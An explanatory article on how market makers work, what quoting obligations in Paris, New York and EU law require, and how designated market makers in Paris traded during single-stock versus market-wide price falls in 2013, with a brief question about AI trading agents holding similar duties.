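# Do obligated market makers withdraw in market-wide falls, and would AI trading agents with the same duties do so too?

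## What does a market maker do, and what counts as withdrawing?

A market maker is a trading firm that stands ready both to buy and to sell an asset at prices it announces in advance. Weaver, in *Minimum obligations of market makers*, a review for the UK government, compares the job to a grocer's. Farmers and shoppers rarely turn up at the same moment, so the grocer buys from the farmer, sells to the shopper later, and keeps the difference between the two prices. Buyers and sellers of shares also rarely turn up at the same moment, so a market maker gives them immediacy, the ability to buy or sell at once.

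### The order book

More than half of the world's financial markets use a limit order book to match buyers and sellers, according to *Limit order books* (Gould, Porter and colleagues, 2010). A trader submits an order with a quantity and the worst price they will accept. If a suitable order is already waiting on the other side, the two trade immediately at the waiting order's price. Otherwise, the new order waits in the book until someone trades against it or its owner cancels it. Orders that trade on arrival are called market orders, and orders that wait are called limit orders.

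The table shows a small book for one stock. It adapts an example from Poser's *Market Makers in Financial Markets*, an article published by the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE), with two lower buying prices added.

| Side | Price | Shares waiting | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell | $100.10 | 100 | Others |
| Sell | $100.05 | 200 | Market maker |
| Sell | $100.02 | 350 | Others |
| Buy | $100.00 | 500 | Others 200 (first in the queue), market maker 300 |
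| Buy | $99.98 | 100 | Others |
| Buy | $99.95 | 300 | Others |
| Buy | $99.90 | 600 | Others |

The bid is the highest price among the waiting buy orders, here $100.00. The ask is the lowest price among the waiting sell orders, here $100.02. The spread is the gap between them, two cents. Depth is the number of shares waiting at a given price, here 500 at the bid. Most exchanges fill the best-priced orders first and, at equal prices, the oldest first, so the other traders' 200 shares at $100.00 trade before the market maker's 300.

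*Latency and Liquidity Provision in a Limit Order Book* (Bonart and Gould, 2015) uses the standard terms, in which a limit order supplies liquidity by giving others something to trade against, and a market order consumes liquidity by using up an order someone else posted. The terms apply to orders rather than firms, so a market maker can supply liquidity at one moment and consume it at the next.

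### How the firm earns the spread, and how it loses money

Market makers earn very small margins on very large volumes. Suppose an investor sends an order to sell 400 shares. The first 200 go to the traders at the front of the queue, and the market maker buys the other 200 at $100.00. It can offer them at $100.02 and earn two cents a share, or $4, if a buyer arrives. But 350 shares are already on offer at that price, so it may prefer to ask $100.01, which would put it at the front of the queue but earn it only one cent a share. Many exchanges also pay a rebate on orders that supply liquidity. In Weaver's illustration, a firm with a one-cent spread and a rebate of $0.0015 on each side of the trade makes 1.3 cents a share, or $1,300 on 100,000 shares.

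Suppose the investor instead wants to sell 1,000 shares at $99.98 or higher. The order fills the bids for all 500 shares at $100.00 and the 100 at $99.98. The 400 unsold shares stay in the book, and $99.98 becomes the new ask. The market maker now owns 300 shares that it bought at $100.00 each, and the best remaining bid is $99.95. If it sells at that price, it loses $15, almost four times what it earned on the smaller order. It could also hold the shares and hope the price rises, or join the queue of sellers at $99.98.

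The market maker may have lost money for either of two reasons. The investor may have known something about the company that the market maker did not. The loss from trading with someone better informed is called adverse selection. Benos and Wetherilt, in *The role of designated market makers in the new trading landscape*, a Bank of England article, point out that prices tend to move against the market maker after such a trade, so it ends up buying high and selling low. Alternatively, the investor may just have needed cash, and the price fell for some other reason before the market maker could resell. This is inventory risk, and it grows with the size of the holding. The market maker often cannot tell which of the two it is facing when it trades, because order books usually hide who is on the other side.

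The firm protects itself mainly through the spread it charges. Poser simplifies the choice of spread to a formula, S = f(I, V, M, N), where S is the spread, I is the firm's inventory, V is net supply and demand, M is price momentum and N is news. Real quoting programs use far more data, but the formula includes the main pressures.

### Voluntary and obligated market makers

Anyone with access to the order book can post both buy and sell orders and try to earn the spread. A voluntary liquidity provider does this for profit and may stop at any time. Many high-frequency traders (firms whose computers place, change and cancel orders within fractions of a second) make markets this way.

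An obligated market maker has agreed with an exchange or a public body to keep quoting both a buying and a selling price, in return for privileges or payment. In Paris and New York, such a firm is called a "designated market maker". Benos and Wetherilt describe the arrangement as a kind of insurance in which other traders pay a premium in good times and the market maker provides some continuity in bad times, when it will probably lose money. The insurance is partial because the agreements allow the market maker to be absent some of the time.

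Market makers existed long before electronic trading, and London's jobbers were doing the job in the late 1700s. In 1871, New York's exchange began trading each stock at a fixed post on the floor. According to a story Weaver repeats, the first "specialist" there was a broker with a broken leg who could not walk between posts, so he sat at one and other brokers left their orders with him. Specialists later became the sole official market makers in their stocks. They ran the auctions, oversaw incoming orders and had a duty to keep trading orderly.

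Computerised trading gradually weakened the specialists' position. From 2006 the exchange's own systems matched electronic orders, and prices that only people on the floor had once known became available everywhere. In October 2008 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, approved replacing specialists with designated market makers. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2008) sets out the new model, in which these firms lost the specialists' advance look at each incoming order. They were also freed from a restriction that had barred specialists from trading for themselves unless an orderly market needed it.

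Electronic firms then entered by buying existing market-making businesses. Getco, for instance, bought Bank of America's and took on its duties in about 850 securities (WatersTechnology, *Getco Buys BofA's NYSE DMM Business*). Today NYSE has three designated market makers, Citadel Securities, Virtu and GTS, and assigns one of them to each listed security. Citadel Securities says it handles about 62% of listings. In a disclosure about its capital, it states that it "deploys or withholds its capital at its sole discretion", subject to regulation. In Paris, by contrast, several designated market makers can serve the same stock, and all of them are electronic (Bellia, Christensen and colleagues, 2026, *Do designated market makers provide liquidity during downward extreme price movements?*).

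### Four responses to a fall

When a price drops quickly, more people want to sell than to buy. The market maker can keep buying by leaving its bid at or near the best price. It can quote wider, moving its prices away from the market, or smaller, cutting the number of shares it will trade. It can cancel its quotes. Or it can sell into the fall by sending sell orders against other people's bids. The research literature calls this leaning with the wind, because the firm trades in the direction of the price drop.

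A market maker withdraws when it cancels its quotes, or when it posts quotes so far from the market or so small that they are of little use. The extreme case is a stub quote, which the SEC (2010) defined as a price so remote that nobody intends to trade at it, such as a bid of one cent. A firm could nominally meet its duty to quote by posting one, until US rules effectively barred the practice in December 2010. In less extreme cases, a cautious quote and a useless one differ only in degree.

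We can use the order book above to put a price on each response. Suppose an investor must sell 600 shares at once. At $100.00 each, the shares would bring in $60,000.

| What the market maker does first | Bids that the investor's 600 shares meet | Investor receives | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its 300-share bid at $100.00 | 500 at $100.00, 100 at $99.98 | $59,998 | $2 |
| Cuts that bid to 100 shares | 300 at $100.00, 100 at $99.98, 200 at $99.95 | $59,988 | $12 |
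| Cancels the bid | 200 at $100.00, 100 at $99.98, 300 at $99.95 | $59,983 | $17 |
| Cancels the bid and sells 300 shares | 300 at $99.95, 300 at $99.90 | $59,955 | $45 |

If the firm moved its bid down to $99.95 instead of cancelling it, the investor would still receive only $59,983, because buy orders for 300 shares are already waiting at that price and would be filled first.

Selling into the fall costs the investor far more than cancelling does. A firm that cancels removes only its own 300-share bid. A firm that also sells competes with the investor for the few remaining buyers, and its sale uses up the best remaining bids from other traders, for another 300 shares. The investor therefore finds 600 fewer shares of demand than before, and the last trade takes place at $99.90 instead of $99.95.

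Not every such sale is an abuse. Poser notes that market makers may have to consume liquidity when their positions move against them, and a firm that bought heavily a minute earlier may only be bringing its holding back under a limit. If bad news has made the stock worth less, selling also brings the price to its proper level sooner. Benos and Wetherilt acknowledge the argument that a market maker who slows such a move makes prices slower to reflect information. In either case, an investor who has to sell now is still worse off.

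A firm can do all this without taking its quotes down. For example, it might keep a small bid and a larger offer in the book throughout one minute of a fall. In that minute, it buys 100 shares from sellers through its bid and sells 200 to bargain hunters through its offer. It also sells 300 with market orders. The firm would fully satisfy a rule that measured only time in the book, even though it finished the minute as a net seller of 400 shares.

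For this reason Bellia and colleagues look at what firms traded as well as at their formal role. Their measure is the trading imbalance, the value of a group's purchases minus the value of its sales over some period:

TI = Σ s × Q × P

Here Q is the number of shares in each trade, P is the price, and s is +1 for a purchase and −1 for a sale. The total splits into aggressive trades, which the group initiated, and passive trades, in which someone else traded against its waiting orders. If we count only shares for simplicity, the firm in the example has an aggressive imbalance of −300 and a passive one of −100. Even its waiting orders, which supplied liquidity, served buyers more than sellers, although sellers are the ones who struggle to find someone to trade with in a fall.

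### One falling stock or many

An extreme price movement is an unusually large price change over seconds or minutes, which researchers identify with a statistical test. A single-stock fall is an extreme downward movement in one stock, and a market-wide fall is one that affects many stocks at the same time. Bellia and colleagues call these unsystematic and systematic events. The boundary between them is a matter of judgement, and a market-wide fall need not include every stock. Bellia and colleagues counted falls in two to four stocks as unsystematic, and their systematic events come from two days on which 13 and 14 of the 37 stocks in their sample fell together.

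The designated market makers in Paris bought when a single stock fell but sold when the whole market fell. Do obligated market makers in general withdraw when many assets fall at once? And would AI trading agents, which choose their own orders using a learned model, do the same under the same duty?

Computers have run most market making for years, but AI agents change where the trading rule comes from. In a conventional program, people write the function that turns inventory, momentum and news into a quote, and they can inspect what it will do when prices drop. Under reinforcement learning, an agent develops its own rule by trial and error, in pursuit of a numerical reward. *Market Making via Reinforcement Learning in China Commodity Market* (2022) applies this method to market making. A duty to keep quoting influences such an agent only as far as its designers have built that duty into the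 reward or into hard limits on its orders. Agents may also be correlated, meaning that their decisions move together more than chance would produce because they share models, data, objectives or risk rules. Several firms could each have signed a separate agreement to stay in the market, and their agents could still stop buying in the same second.

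## How much absence do the obligations allow?

The obligations in Paris, New York and EU law all let market makers leave the market for part of the day or quote far from the best price. In Paris in 2013, a firm could miss 25.5 minutes of each session, long enough to sit out two extreme falls of average length. New York's exchange requires a quote at all times, but for most of the day that quote can be 8% or more from the best price. Since 2018, EU law has required market makers to be present for only half of the trading day. It also lifts the duty when extreme volatility triggers the trading safeguards for most instruments.

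### The Paris scheme

The Paris stock exchange signs up its designated market makers through a programme called Supplemental Liquidity Provision. Bellia and colleagues describe the programme's terms for 2012 and 2013, and their trading data cover 2013. The exchange, then called NYSE Euronext, introduced the programme to protect its market share from rival venues such as Chi-X and BATS. Member firms had to trade electronically and with their own money, and they could not pass off customers' orders as market making.

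| Duty | From 2012 | From June 3, 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Quotes on both sides of the book | 95% of the continuous session | Unchanged |
| Amount shown at the best price | At least €5,000 | Unchanged |
| Time at the best price, each stock | 10% | 10%, averaged over the month |
| Time at the best price, whole basket | None | 25%, averaged over the basket and the month |
| Trades through waiting orders, whole programme | None | 0.70% of the month's volume on four venues |
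| Trades through waiting orders, each stock | None | 0.1% |

A basket is a group of stocks that the exchange assigns to a firm. The 95% duty is the strictest in the table, but a quote at any price satisfied it, so a firm could leave a bid several per cent below the market and still count as present.

The duty to be at the best price was harder to satisfy with a useless quote, but the exchange ignored a firm's place in the queue. Time counted towards the duty as soon as one of the firm's orders was at the best price, even if orders for thousands of other shares were ahead of it. A firm could therefore build up time at the best price with little chance of having to trade. The minimum volumes introduced in June 2013 made this harder, because they required a firm to complete some trades through its waiting orders.

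In return, the firm paid lower fees. The exchange charged 0.55 basis points (hundredths of one per cent) on an ordinary trade, whether the trader supplied or consumed liquidity. A market maker that met its targets could pay as little as 0.30 basis points when it consumed liquidity and receive a rebate of up to 0.20 when it supplied it. The maximum rebate rose to 0.22 in June 2013. At the best rates after that change, a market maker paid €30 or received €22 on €1 million of shares, where another trader would have paid €55. Market makers with weaker records got rates in between.

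Tax relief could be worth much more. From August 2012, France taxed purchases of French shares at 20 basis points, or €2,000 on €1 million, and taxed high-frequency trading separately. High-frequency traders could avoid these taxes by signing a market-making agreement or by holding no inventory. The agreement therefore mattered most to firms that might have to keep the shares they bought, as buyers in a falling market often do.

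The penalty for falling short was losing the contract. The exchange initially gave firms two months to meet the requirements. If it then ended a firm's contract, the firm went back to paying 0.55 points on every trade and lost its discounts on data feeds and colocation (keeping its computers beside the exchange's).

Under these terms, a firm earned nothing extra for staying in a distressed market. The average extreme price fall in Bellia and colleagues' sample was 1.35%. A firm that bought €5,000 of shares at the start of such a fall would have been down €67.50 at the bottom and received a rebate of at most 11 cents on the purchase.

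### 25.5 minutes a day

Continuous trading in Paris runs from 9:00 a.m. to 5:30 p.m., which is 510 minutes. A firm that must be present for 95% of that time may be absent for the other 5%:

510 × 0.05 = 25.5 minutes

The 148 extreme falls that Bellia and colleagues found lasted 9.5 minutes on average. A firm could cancel every quote throughout two falls of that length in one day and still have 6.5 of its 25.5 minutes of permitted absence left. Any given stock rarely had even one fall in a day. The engineering company Alstom had the most, with ten in the year. Ten falls of average length would total 95 minutes, less than four days' allowance.

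The longest falls lasted about 45 minutes. To meet the 95% duty, a firm that was otherwise present all day would have needed to quote for at least 19.5 of those minutes. It could have done so with a bid well below the market, since the duty did not depend on price.

The exchange's safeguards did not make up for the market makers' absence. Paris confines prices to a "collar", a band around a reference price. If an order would breach the band, the exchange can halt the stock and restart trading with an auction. None of the 148 falls triggered these measures, so trading continued throughout.

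### New York's designated market makers

*Rules of New York Stock Exchange LLC* imposes a broader duty on designated market makers, who must trade for their own account to help keep the market fair and orderly, "insofar as reasonably practicable". This means limiting jumps between successive prices, keeping reasonable depth in the book, and stepping in when buyers and sellers are temporarily out of balance. They must also help run the auctions that open and close trading and those that restart a stock after a halt, supplying liquidity "as needed". The exchange's guidelines on depth for each stock are only advisory.

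These duties don't specify an amount of time, and they come closest to requiring a firm to buy when everyone else is selling. They are also hard to enforce in a sudden fall, because a firm that stops buying for ten minutes can argue that continuing was not reasonably practicable, and the exchange has to judge whether that is true.

The measurable duties are much lighter. The firm must keep a bid and an offer in the book continuously, each for at least one round lot, usually 100 shares. It must also have a bid or an offer at the best price in the country for a minimum share of the day:

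- 10% for stocks that trade a million or more shares a day;
- 15% for less active stocks;
- 25% for exchange-traded products, such as index funds.

A firm that must be at the best price for 10% of the 390-minute trading day has to be there for 39 minutes and can be away for the other 351. The rule counts time with "a bid or an offer" at the best price, so in a fall a firm could build up that time by only offering shares for sale.

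For the rest of the day, the firm's quotes only have to stay within a set percentage of the best price. For larger stocks, that is 8% for most of the day and 20% in the first 15 minutes and the last 25. For other stocks, it is 28%, or 30% if the share price is below $1. If a quote met the limit when the firm entered it, the firm can leave it in place as the market moves away. For a large stock at midday, the firm doesn't have to replace the quote until the gap reaches 9.5%.

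The SEC's *Notice of Filing of a Proposed Rule Change Amending Rule 104* (2010) explains where these numbers came from. Regulators had recently begun pausing trading in large stocks that moved by 10%, and the exchange subtracted two percentage points to get 8%. The exchange wanted to prevent trades at stub quotes, and an 8% limit is enough for that, but it does little for someone trying to sell in an ordinary crash. If the best bid is $100, the market maker can bid $92. The largest of the Paris falls was 5.18%, so a bid 8% below the starting price would not have traded in any of them.

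The band also moves with the market, so the rule never requires a market maker to hold a price. If the best bid drops from $100 to $95, a market maker can enter a new bid at $87.40.

One New York duty does address selling into the fall. It applies when a firm makes an "aggressing transaction", which for a sale means hitting the published bid at a new, lower price. The firm must then post its own bid, of a size in keeping with the sale, by the time the price reaches a level set in the exchange's guidelines. If the sale was for at least 10,000 shares or $200,000, and used up more than half of the published bid, the firm must post its bid immediately. A firm could gain time by splitting its selling into smaller pieces, but the exchange can still require an immediate bid, depending on how much the firm has traded and at what prices.

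In the last ten minutes of trading, the firm may not make such a sale if it would set a new low for the day. One of the exceptions covers trades that reduce the firm's position, so a market maker that bought heavily during an afternoon fall may still sell what it bought at a new low just before the close.

In October 2023, NYSE proposed to drop this ban and to require firms to return in the same size as their sale. NYSE argued that other market makers could already trade this way at any time of day "virtually without restriction" and with no specific duty to return. According to the SEC's *Notice of Withdrawal of Proposed Rule Change* (2024), the exchange withdrew the plan, and the earlier wording stayed in force.

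### Ordinary registered market makers

A firm can also register as a market maker on a US exchange without becoming a stock's designated market maker. The minimum obligation Poser describes is the same on every US stock exchange. The firm must keep a bid and an offer for 100 shares within 8% to 30% of the best price, but it doesn't have to quote at the best price for any minimum time. For a $100 stock, a bid for 100 shares at $92, or $9,200 in total, could be enough to meet the bid requirement.

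Some firms register as market makers mainly for the privileges. They can sell shares short without first arranging to borrow them, they get two extra days to deal with failed deliveries, and they avoid certain regulatory fees. The number of registered market makers in a stock is therefore a poor guide to how many buyers the stock would have in a fall.

Designated firms usually exceed their minimum. According to Poser, they had at least 1,000 shares posted within 2% of the best price in S&P 500 companies for 43% of the trading day in 2021. Poser works for the exchange and offers the figure as a selling point, but the firms displayed less than that for more than half of an average day.

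### What New York pays for

The exchange encourages firms to exceed the minimum by paying a higher rebate for more time at the best price. The rates below, from NYSE's *Price List 2025* (2025), apply to designated market makers when they supply liquidity in stocks priced at $1 or more.

| Time at the best price during the month | Rebate per share, active stocks | Rebate per share, less active stocks |
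|---|---|---|
| Below the minimum | $0.0015 | $0.0015 |
| At least 10% | $0.0027 | – |
| At least 15% | – | $0.0035 |
| At least 20% | $0.0031 | – |
| At least 30% | $0.0034 | $0.0045 |
| At least 50% | $0.0035 | – |

For active stocks, the firm must also meet targets for quote size. Above the first step, it must meet targets for its share of the liquidity supplied on the exchange as well. The firm can earn a little more by improving on its 2019 record.

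Going from 10% of the time to 50% raises the rebate in an active stock by $0.0008 a share. If a $100 stock falls by the Paris average of 1.35%, a firm that bought at the start loses $1.35 a share, nearly 1,700 times the extra rebate. The rebate schedule gives firms a reason to compete for the front of the queue on ordinary days, when the risk is small.

A recent change has weakened the link between a firm's conduct and its reward a little further. US rules now require that traders be able to work out a fee or rebate when they trade. To comply, the exchange bases each month's rates on the firm's activity in the previous month, as the SEC's *Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness of Proposed Rule Change* (2026) describes. The firm's rebate rate is therefore already fixed when a fall begins. Withdrawing can affect only the next month's rate, and only through the monthly average.

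### EU law since 2018

The Paris firms in Bellia and colleagues' data worked under the exchange's own scheme. EU-wide rules came later, under the securities law MiFID II. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/578* (2017) sets out the details and has applied since January 3, 2018.

EU law turns some voluntary liquidity providers into obligated ones. A firm that trades by algorithm must sign an agreement with a venue if it makes markets there for at least half of the trading hours on at least half of the trading days in a month. Making markets means posting a bid and an offer at the same time, at competitive prices and in sizes that differ by no more than 50%. Prices are competitive if they fall within a maximum spread set by the venue, and the regulation gives no figure for that spread.

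The agreement must then require such quotes for at least 50% of trading hours, calculated separately for each day. On the Paris timetable, a market maker can therefore be absent for up to 255 minutes a day, which is ten times the 2013 allowance and enough for 26 average falls in a row. An exchange can demand more than 50%.

The requirement for comparable sizes covers only the quotes that a firm flags as part of its market-making agreement. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, confirms in its *Questions and Answers On MiFID II and MiFIR market structures topics* (2022) that a market maker with both required quotes in place may add more orders on either side. During a fall, a firm could therefore meet the duty with a small matching bid and offer, then post extra shares for sale, making its total offer much larger than its bid.

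Under this regulation, each venue defines "stressed market conditions" by large short-term changes in price and volume, and must also treat the restart of trading after a volatility halt as stressed. The duty to quote continues in these conditions. For liquid shares and certain related products, the venue must offer rewards for supplying liquidity under stress, while rewards in normal conditions are optional. The Paris scheme of 2013 had no reward for supplying liquidity under stress.

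Venues may set different quoting duties for stressed periods, but ESMA says these duties can never fall below the 50% minimum and that a lighter duty does not count as a reward. Venues also may not pay every market maker regardless of whether it met the stressed-market targets.

### Exceptional circumstances

The duty stops applying in "exceptional circumstances". Under Article 3(a) of the regulation, these include extreme volatility that triggers "volatility mechanisms for the majority of financial instruments" traded on a segment of the venue, or for the majority of their underlying assets. *Article 3 Exceptional circumstances*, a legal database entry, lists this wording as applicable since January 2018 with no known changes.

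Even a sharp market-wide fall suspends the duty to quote only if it triggers the venue's safeguards in more than half of the instruments on the segment. On the evidence Bellia and colleagues give, the two market-wide falls in the Paris sample would not have qualified, because each hit fewer than half of the stocks studied and no stock reached its collar. Under today's law, the market makers would still have had a duty to quote, but they could have left for the whole of either fall without breaching the 50% minimum.

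The practical case for the exemption is that when most of a market has halted, little continuous trading is left to quote in, and a firm may be unable to hedge one stock by trading another. The difficulty comes when trading restarts, because sellers may have been waiting for some time. The agreement must state what the firm has to do at that point, but the regulation lets the venue and the firm decide what that duty is. The venue must announce when the exceptional circumstances begin and when normal trading resumes, and it cannot extend an exemption for volatility beyond the close of the market.

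Another exemption, Article 3(d), covers an individual market maker that cannot manage its risks prudently because of a technical failure, a ban on short selling that prevents it from hedging, or problems with its regulatory capital, its access to clearing or its margin (the collateral it must post against its positions). Margin demands can rise for many firms at once when the whole market falls, so several market makers might separately qualify in the same hour, even if most of the venue's safeguards have not been triggered. The venue does not have to publish these cases, although it must publish the market-wide ones.

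War, industrial action, civil unrest and cyber sabotage also suspend the duty, as do disorderly conditions such as a failing exchange system or many erroneous orders. A venue cannot add to this list. Scheduled news, such as an economic announcement, does not suspend the duty, even if prices move sharply when it comes out.

### Why an average binds least in the worst minutes

Suppose a day has T minutes, and quoting in minute t has an expected cost of c(t), which is negative when the firm expects a profit. Let x(t) be 1 if the firm quotes in that minute and 0 if it does not. A rule that requires average presence of p is then:

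(1/T) × Σ x(t) ≥ p

A firm can comply at the lowest cost by quoting in every profitable minute and skipping the minutes with the largest losses, up to a total of (1 − p) × T. In Paris, T was 510 and p was 0.95, so the firm could be absent for 25.5 minutes. On a day with 500 profitable minutes and 10 loss-making ones, it would quote for 500 minutes even without an agreement. The rule requires only 484.5, so it doesn't change the firm's behaviour. It does so only when more than 25.5 minutes are loss-making, and even then the firm can skip the minutes with the largest losses.

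A real firm does not know in the morning which minutes will be the worst, so it may save some of its allowance for later. But any unused daily allowance expires at the close, so the firm has less reason to save it as the day goes on.

The table shows how much of each allowance a firm would use by missing all of one 9.5-minute fall. The monthly figures assume 21 trading days, and the EU figure is based on the Paris session.

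| Duty | Permitted time away | Share used by one fall |
|---|---|---|
| Paris, quotes on both sides | 25.5 minutes a day | 37% |
| EU minimum, quotes on both sides | 255 minutes a day | 3.7% |
| New York, best price in an active stock | 351 minutes a day | 2.7% |
| Paris, best price across the basket | 8,033 minutes a month | 0.12% |

The longer the period over which presence is measured, the less a single fall affects whether a firm meets its obligation. Under the Paris basket rule, a firm that would normally have been at the best price for a quarter of those 9.5 minutes loses about 2.4 minutes of presence by withdrawing, and it can make up that time on any quiet afternoon that month.

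Averages over time also give every minute equal weight, although sellers most need a buyer in only a few of them. In the Paris sample, the average fall lasted 1.87% of the trading day but accounted for about 21% of that day's sell-side activity, according to Bellia and colleagues. The minimum volumes of June 2013 were better in this respect because busy minutes count for more when volume is measured. But a firm could still withdraw during a fall and reach the minimums later in the month, or reach them by selling through its waiting offers, which doesn't help other sellers.

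A stock with several market makers can still be left with none during a fall. Market makers face similar losses at similar times, so five firms that may each be absent for 5% of the day could all use their 25.5 minutes during the same fall and still meet their obligations. If their absences were random and independent, all five would be missing together for only about one minute in 3.2 million.

Exchanges have reasons to accept averages anyway. Systems fail, and a firm forced to buy without limit in a collapse could go bankrupt. Firms would also want far more than a fraction of a basis point to promise never to leave. And a market maker may have reasons to stay beyond its contract, such as the chance to buy at low prices before a rebound or, in New York, a good record to show companies that are choosing a designated firm. A Paris market maker that kept a competitive bid in place throughout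 a ten-minute fall did more than its agreement required.

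## What did obligated market makers do in Paris when one stock fell, and when many did?

Bellia and colleagues found that in 2013, the investment banks that had signed up as market makers in Paris bought shares throughout the typical single-stock fall. In market-wide falls, the banks sold during the last third of the drop. The specialist high-frequency firms with the same agreement showed a similar but much weaker pattern, and it is hard to tell whether their trading changed at all. The study's evidence on market-wide falls comes from only two mornings, April 17 and September 3.

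### Who traded, and for whom

The study covers 37 of the 40 stocks in the CAC 40, the main index of large French companies. The other three traded mainly outside Paris. The data record every order from submission to execution or cancellation, with timestamps in microseconds, and show which side initiated each trade.

Two sets of labels identify the traders. The exchange makes its members flag each order by purpose, such as market making under the agreement, trading for the firm itself, or trading for a client. Separately, the French markets regulator, the AMF, classified firms by how quickly they cancelled their orders. It divided the fast ones into pure high-frequency companies, such as Citadel and Virtu, and investment banks that also trade at high frequency, such as Goldman Sachs. Bellia and colleagues combined the two sets of labels into groups:

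- bank market makers, meaning investment banks trading under the market-making agreement;
- pure high-frequency market makers, meaning specialist firms trading under the same agreement;
- banks' own-account traders, who use the bank's money and have no duty to quote;
- bank clients, who reach the market through a bank's systems;
- bank affiliates, meaning companies in the same corporate group as an exchange member;
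- slow traders, meaning everyone the AMF did not class as high-frequency, whether they traded for themselves or for clients.

The two groups of market makers, the banks' own-account traders, and the bank clients together made up about 76% of trading by value. Slow traders, none of whom had signed a market-making agreement, made up 18%.

### How the test finds a fall

To study extreme falls, researchers need a way to tell a steady slide from ordinary noise. Christensen, Oomen and Renò (2020), in *The drift burst hypothesis*, devised the test that the Paris study uses. They start from a standard model of how a price moves:

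dp = μ dt + σ dW + dJ

Here p is the logarithm of the price. The drift, μ, is the speed and direction of the trend. The volatility, σ, is the size of the random movements dW, and dJ stands for sudden jumps. Over an interval of length Δ, the drift moves the price in proportion to Δ, while the random part moves it in proportion to √Δ. Shortening the interval from 100 minutes to one therefore shrinks the drift's contribution 100-fold but the random part's only tenfold. Over a few minutes, the drift is usually so small that researchers ignore it. A drift burst is a short period in which the trend becomes strong enough to outweigh the random movements.

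The test compares an estimate of the drift with an estimate of the volatility:

T = √(h / K₂) × μ̂ / σ̂

The estimated drift, μ̂, is an average of recent returns that gives the newest ones the most weight. The estimated volatility, σ̂, comes from the squares of those returns. The bandwidth h sets how fast the weights fade, and K₂ is a constant, here ½, that depends on the shape of the weights. Bellia and colleagues used a bandwidth of five minutes for the drift and 25 minutes for the volatility. Without a drift burst, T behaves like a draw from a standard normal distribution. A large negative value means the price is falling more steadily than chance would explain.

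When h is five minutes, the factor in front of the ratio is √10, or about 3.2. If a stock's price typically moves by 0.05% in a minute, it would have to keep falling by about 0.08% a minute to bring T down to −4.9. A stock that is twice as volatile would have to fall twice as fast.

The average threshold in the Paris study is −4.9. Bellia and colleagues calculated T every second from 9:30 a.m., or 28,800 times per stock per day. A threshold of −3.1 would give 99.9% confidence for a single calculation, but it would produce many false alarms over so many calculations, so they used simulations to set a stricter one. *Sequential Cauchy Combination Test for Multiple Testing Problems with Financial Applications* (2023) treats the drift burst test as one case of this general problem of repeated testing.

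The main example is the engineering company Technip. Its price began to slide at about 11:50 a.m. and reached its low a few seconds after 12:05, having lost 2.35% in 15 minutes, then recovered part of the loss. The slide consisted of small steps. The day's largest ten-second drop, 0.25%, came before 11:00, during a choppy period in which the price ended up roughly where it had started. Brogaard and colleagues, in their 2018 study of high-frequency traders, searched for the largest ten-second moves. That method picks out Technip's choppy period and misses the slide. Across the whole sample, it finds only 39 of the 148 falls.

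The date of the example is uncertain. Bellia and colleagues give it as June 25, 2013, but their appendix lists a Technip fall on July 25, from 11:52:35 to 12:05:16, and none in June.

Drift bursts are fairly common. Christensen and colleagues found more than a thousand in heavily traded futures on shares, bonds, currencies and commodities, or about one a week. Prices then reversed in roughly two thirds of cases. They connect the test to a 1988 model by Grossman and Miller, in which the trend relative to volatility depends on how many market makers are competing to take an order:

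μ / σ = s × γ × σ × P₀ / (1 + M)

Here s is the size of the order, γ is the market makers' risk aversion, P₀ is the starting price and M is the number of market makers. If M drops from nine to four, the ratio doubles.

The model also suggests that the Paris sample includes only falls that market makers failed to prevent. When they absorb a wave of selling, the price doesn't trend, so the test doesn't detect a fall. The study therefore can't show how often market makers prevented falls, only how they traded when prices fell anyway. This limit applies to single-stock and market-wide falls alike, so it doesn't by itself explain why market makers behaved differently in the two.

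### The falls and their stages

The 148 falls hit 34 of the 37 stocks. The smallest was a 0.37% drop in the drinks company Pernod Ricard over about three minutes, and the largest was a 5.18% drop in the chipmaker STMicroelectronics over six and a half minutes. In an average fall, about €4.6 million of shares changed hands, and sell orders outweighed buy orders by about €1.3 million. Of the 148 falls, 27 were market-wide. The other 121 make up the single-stock group, although some overlapped with falls in one to three other stocks. On August 27, for example, Sanofi, Saint-Gobain, Lafarge and Essilor all reached their lows within half a minute.

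Bellia and colleagues counted each fall as starting when T last crossed −1 on its way down and ending when T was lowest. They divided each fall into equal early, intermediate and late stages. For the Technip fall in the appendix, each stage lasted a little over four minutes. They also examined a period before each fall that was twice as long as the fall, and a recovery period three times as long.

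### Measuring who bought and who sold

For every ten seconds, the researchers calculated each group's trading imbalance, its purchases minus its sales. They then estimated a regression for each group, which in simplified form is:

imbalance = constant + Σ bₛ × Dₛ + recent imbalances + controls + error

Dₛ is 1 during stage s of the fall and 0 otherwise, so the coefficient bₛ measures how much more the group bought in that stage than in the rest of the day, other things equal. The regression includes the "recent imbalances" of every group over the previous five intervals because buying tends to follow buying. It also controls for the stock's return, the volume traded and the spread, with an adjustment for each stock. It leaves out falls shorter than 100 seconds, which removes a few single-stock falls and no market-wide ones.

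The coefficients are in standard deviations so that large and small stocks can be compared. A value of +0.228 means the group's net buying in each ten-second interval was 0.228 standard deviations higher than it would otherwise have been. In the table, † marks coefficients that Bellia and colleagues report as different from zero at the 5% level.

| Group | One stock: early | One stock: intermediate | One stock: late | Many: early | Many: intermediate | Many: late |
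|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank market makers | +0.290† | +0.176† | +0.228† | +0.013 | −0.162 | −0.373† |
| Pure high-frequency market makers | +0.078 | −0.025 | +0.017 | −0.053 | −0.132† | −0.089 |
| Banks' own-account traders | −0.145† | −0.056 | −0.007 | −0.155† | −0.350† | −0.086 |
| Bank clients | −0.020 | −0.084† | −0.266† | +0.048 | +0.135 | 0.000 |
| Bank affiliates | +0.055 | +0.102† | +0.206† | +0.009 | −0.244† | −0.708† |
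| Slow traders | −0.045 | −0.029 | −0.012 | +0.177† | +0.472† | +0.543† |

When a single stock fell, banks' own-account traders sold first and bank clients sold later. Bank market makers bought at every stage. When many stocks fell, own-account traders again sold first, but the bank market makers did not buy. By the late stage they were selling, and the slow traders were buying.

For bank market makers, the late-stage coefficient is +0.228 in single-stock falls and −0.373 in market-wide ones. The gap of 0.60 is more than three times its standard error of about 0.18, if we take the reported standard errors at face value and treat the two samples as independent. For the pure high-frequency market makers, the same calculation shows no difference significant at the 5% level in any stage. They sold in the intermediate stage of market-wide falls, but their behaviour in single-stock falls was too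 close to neutral for a clear contrast.

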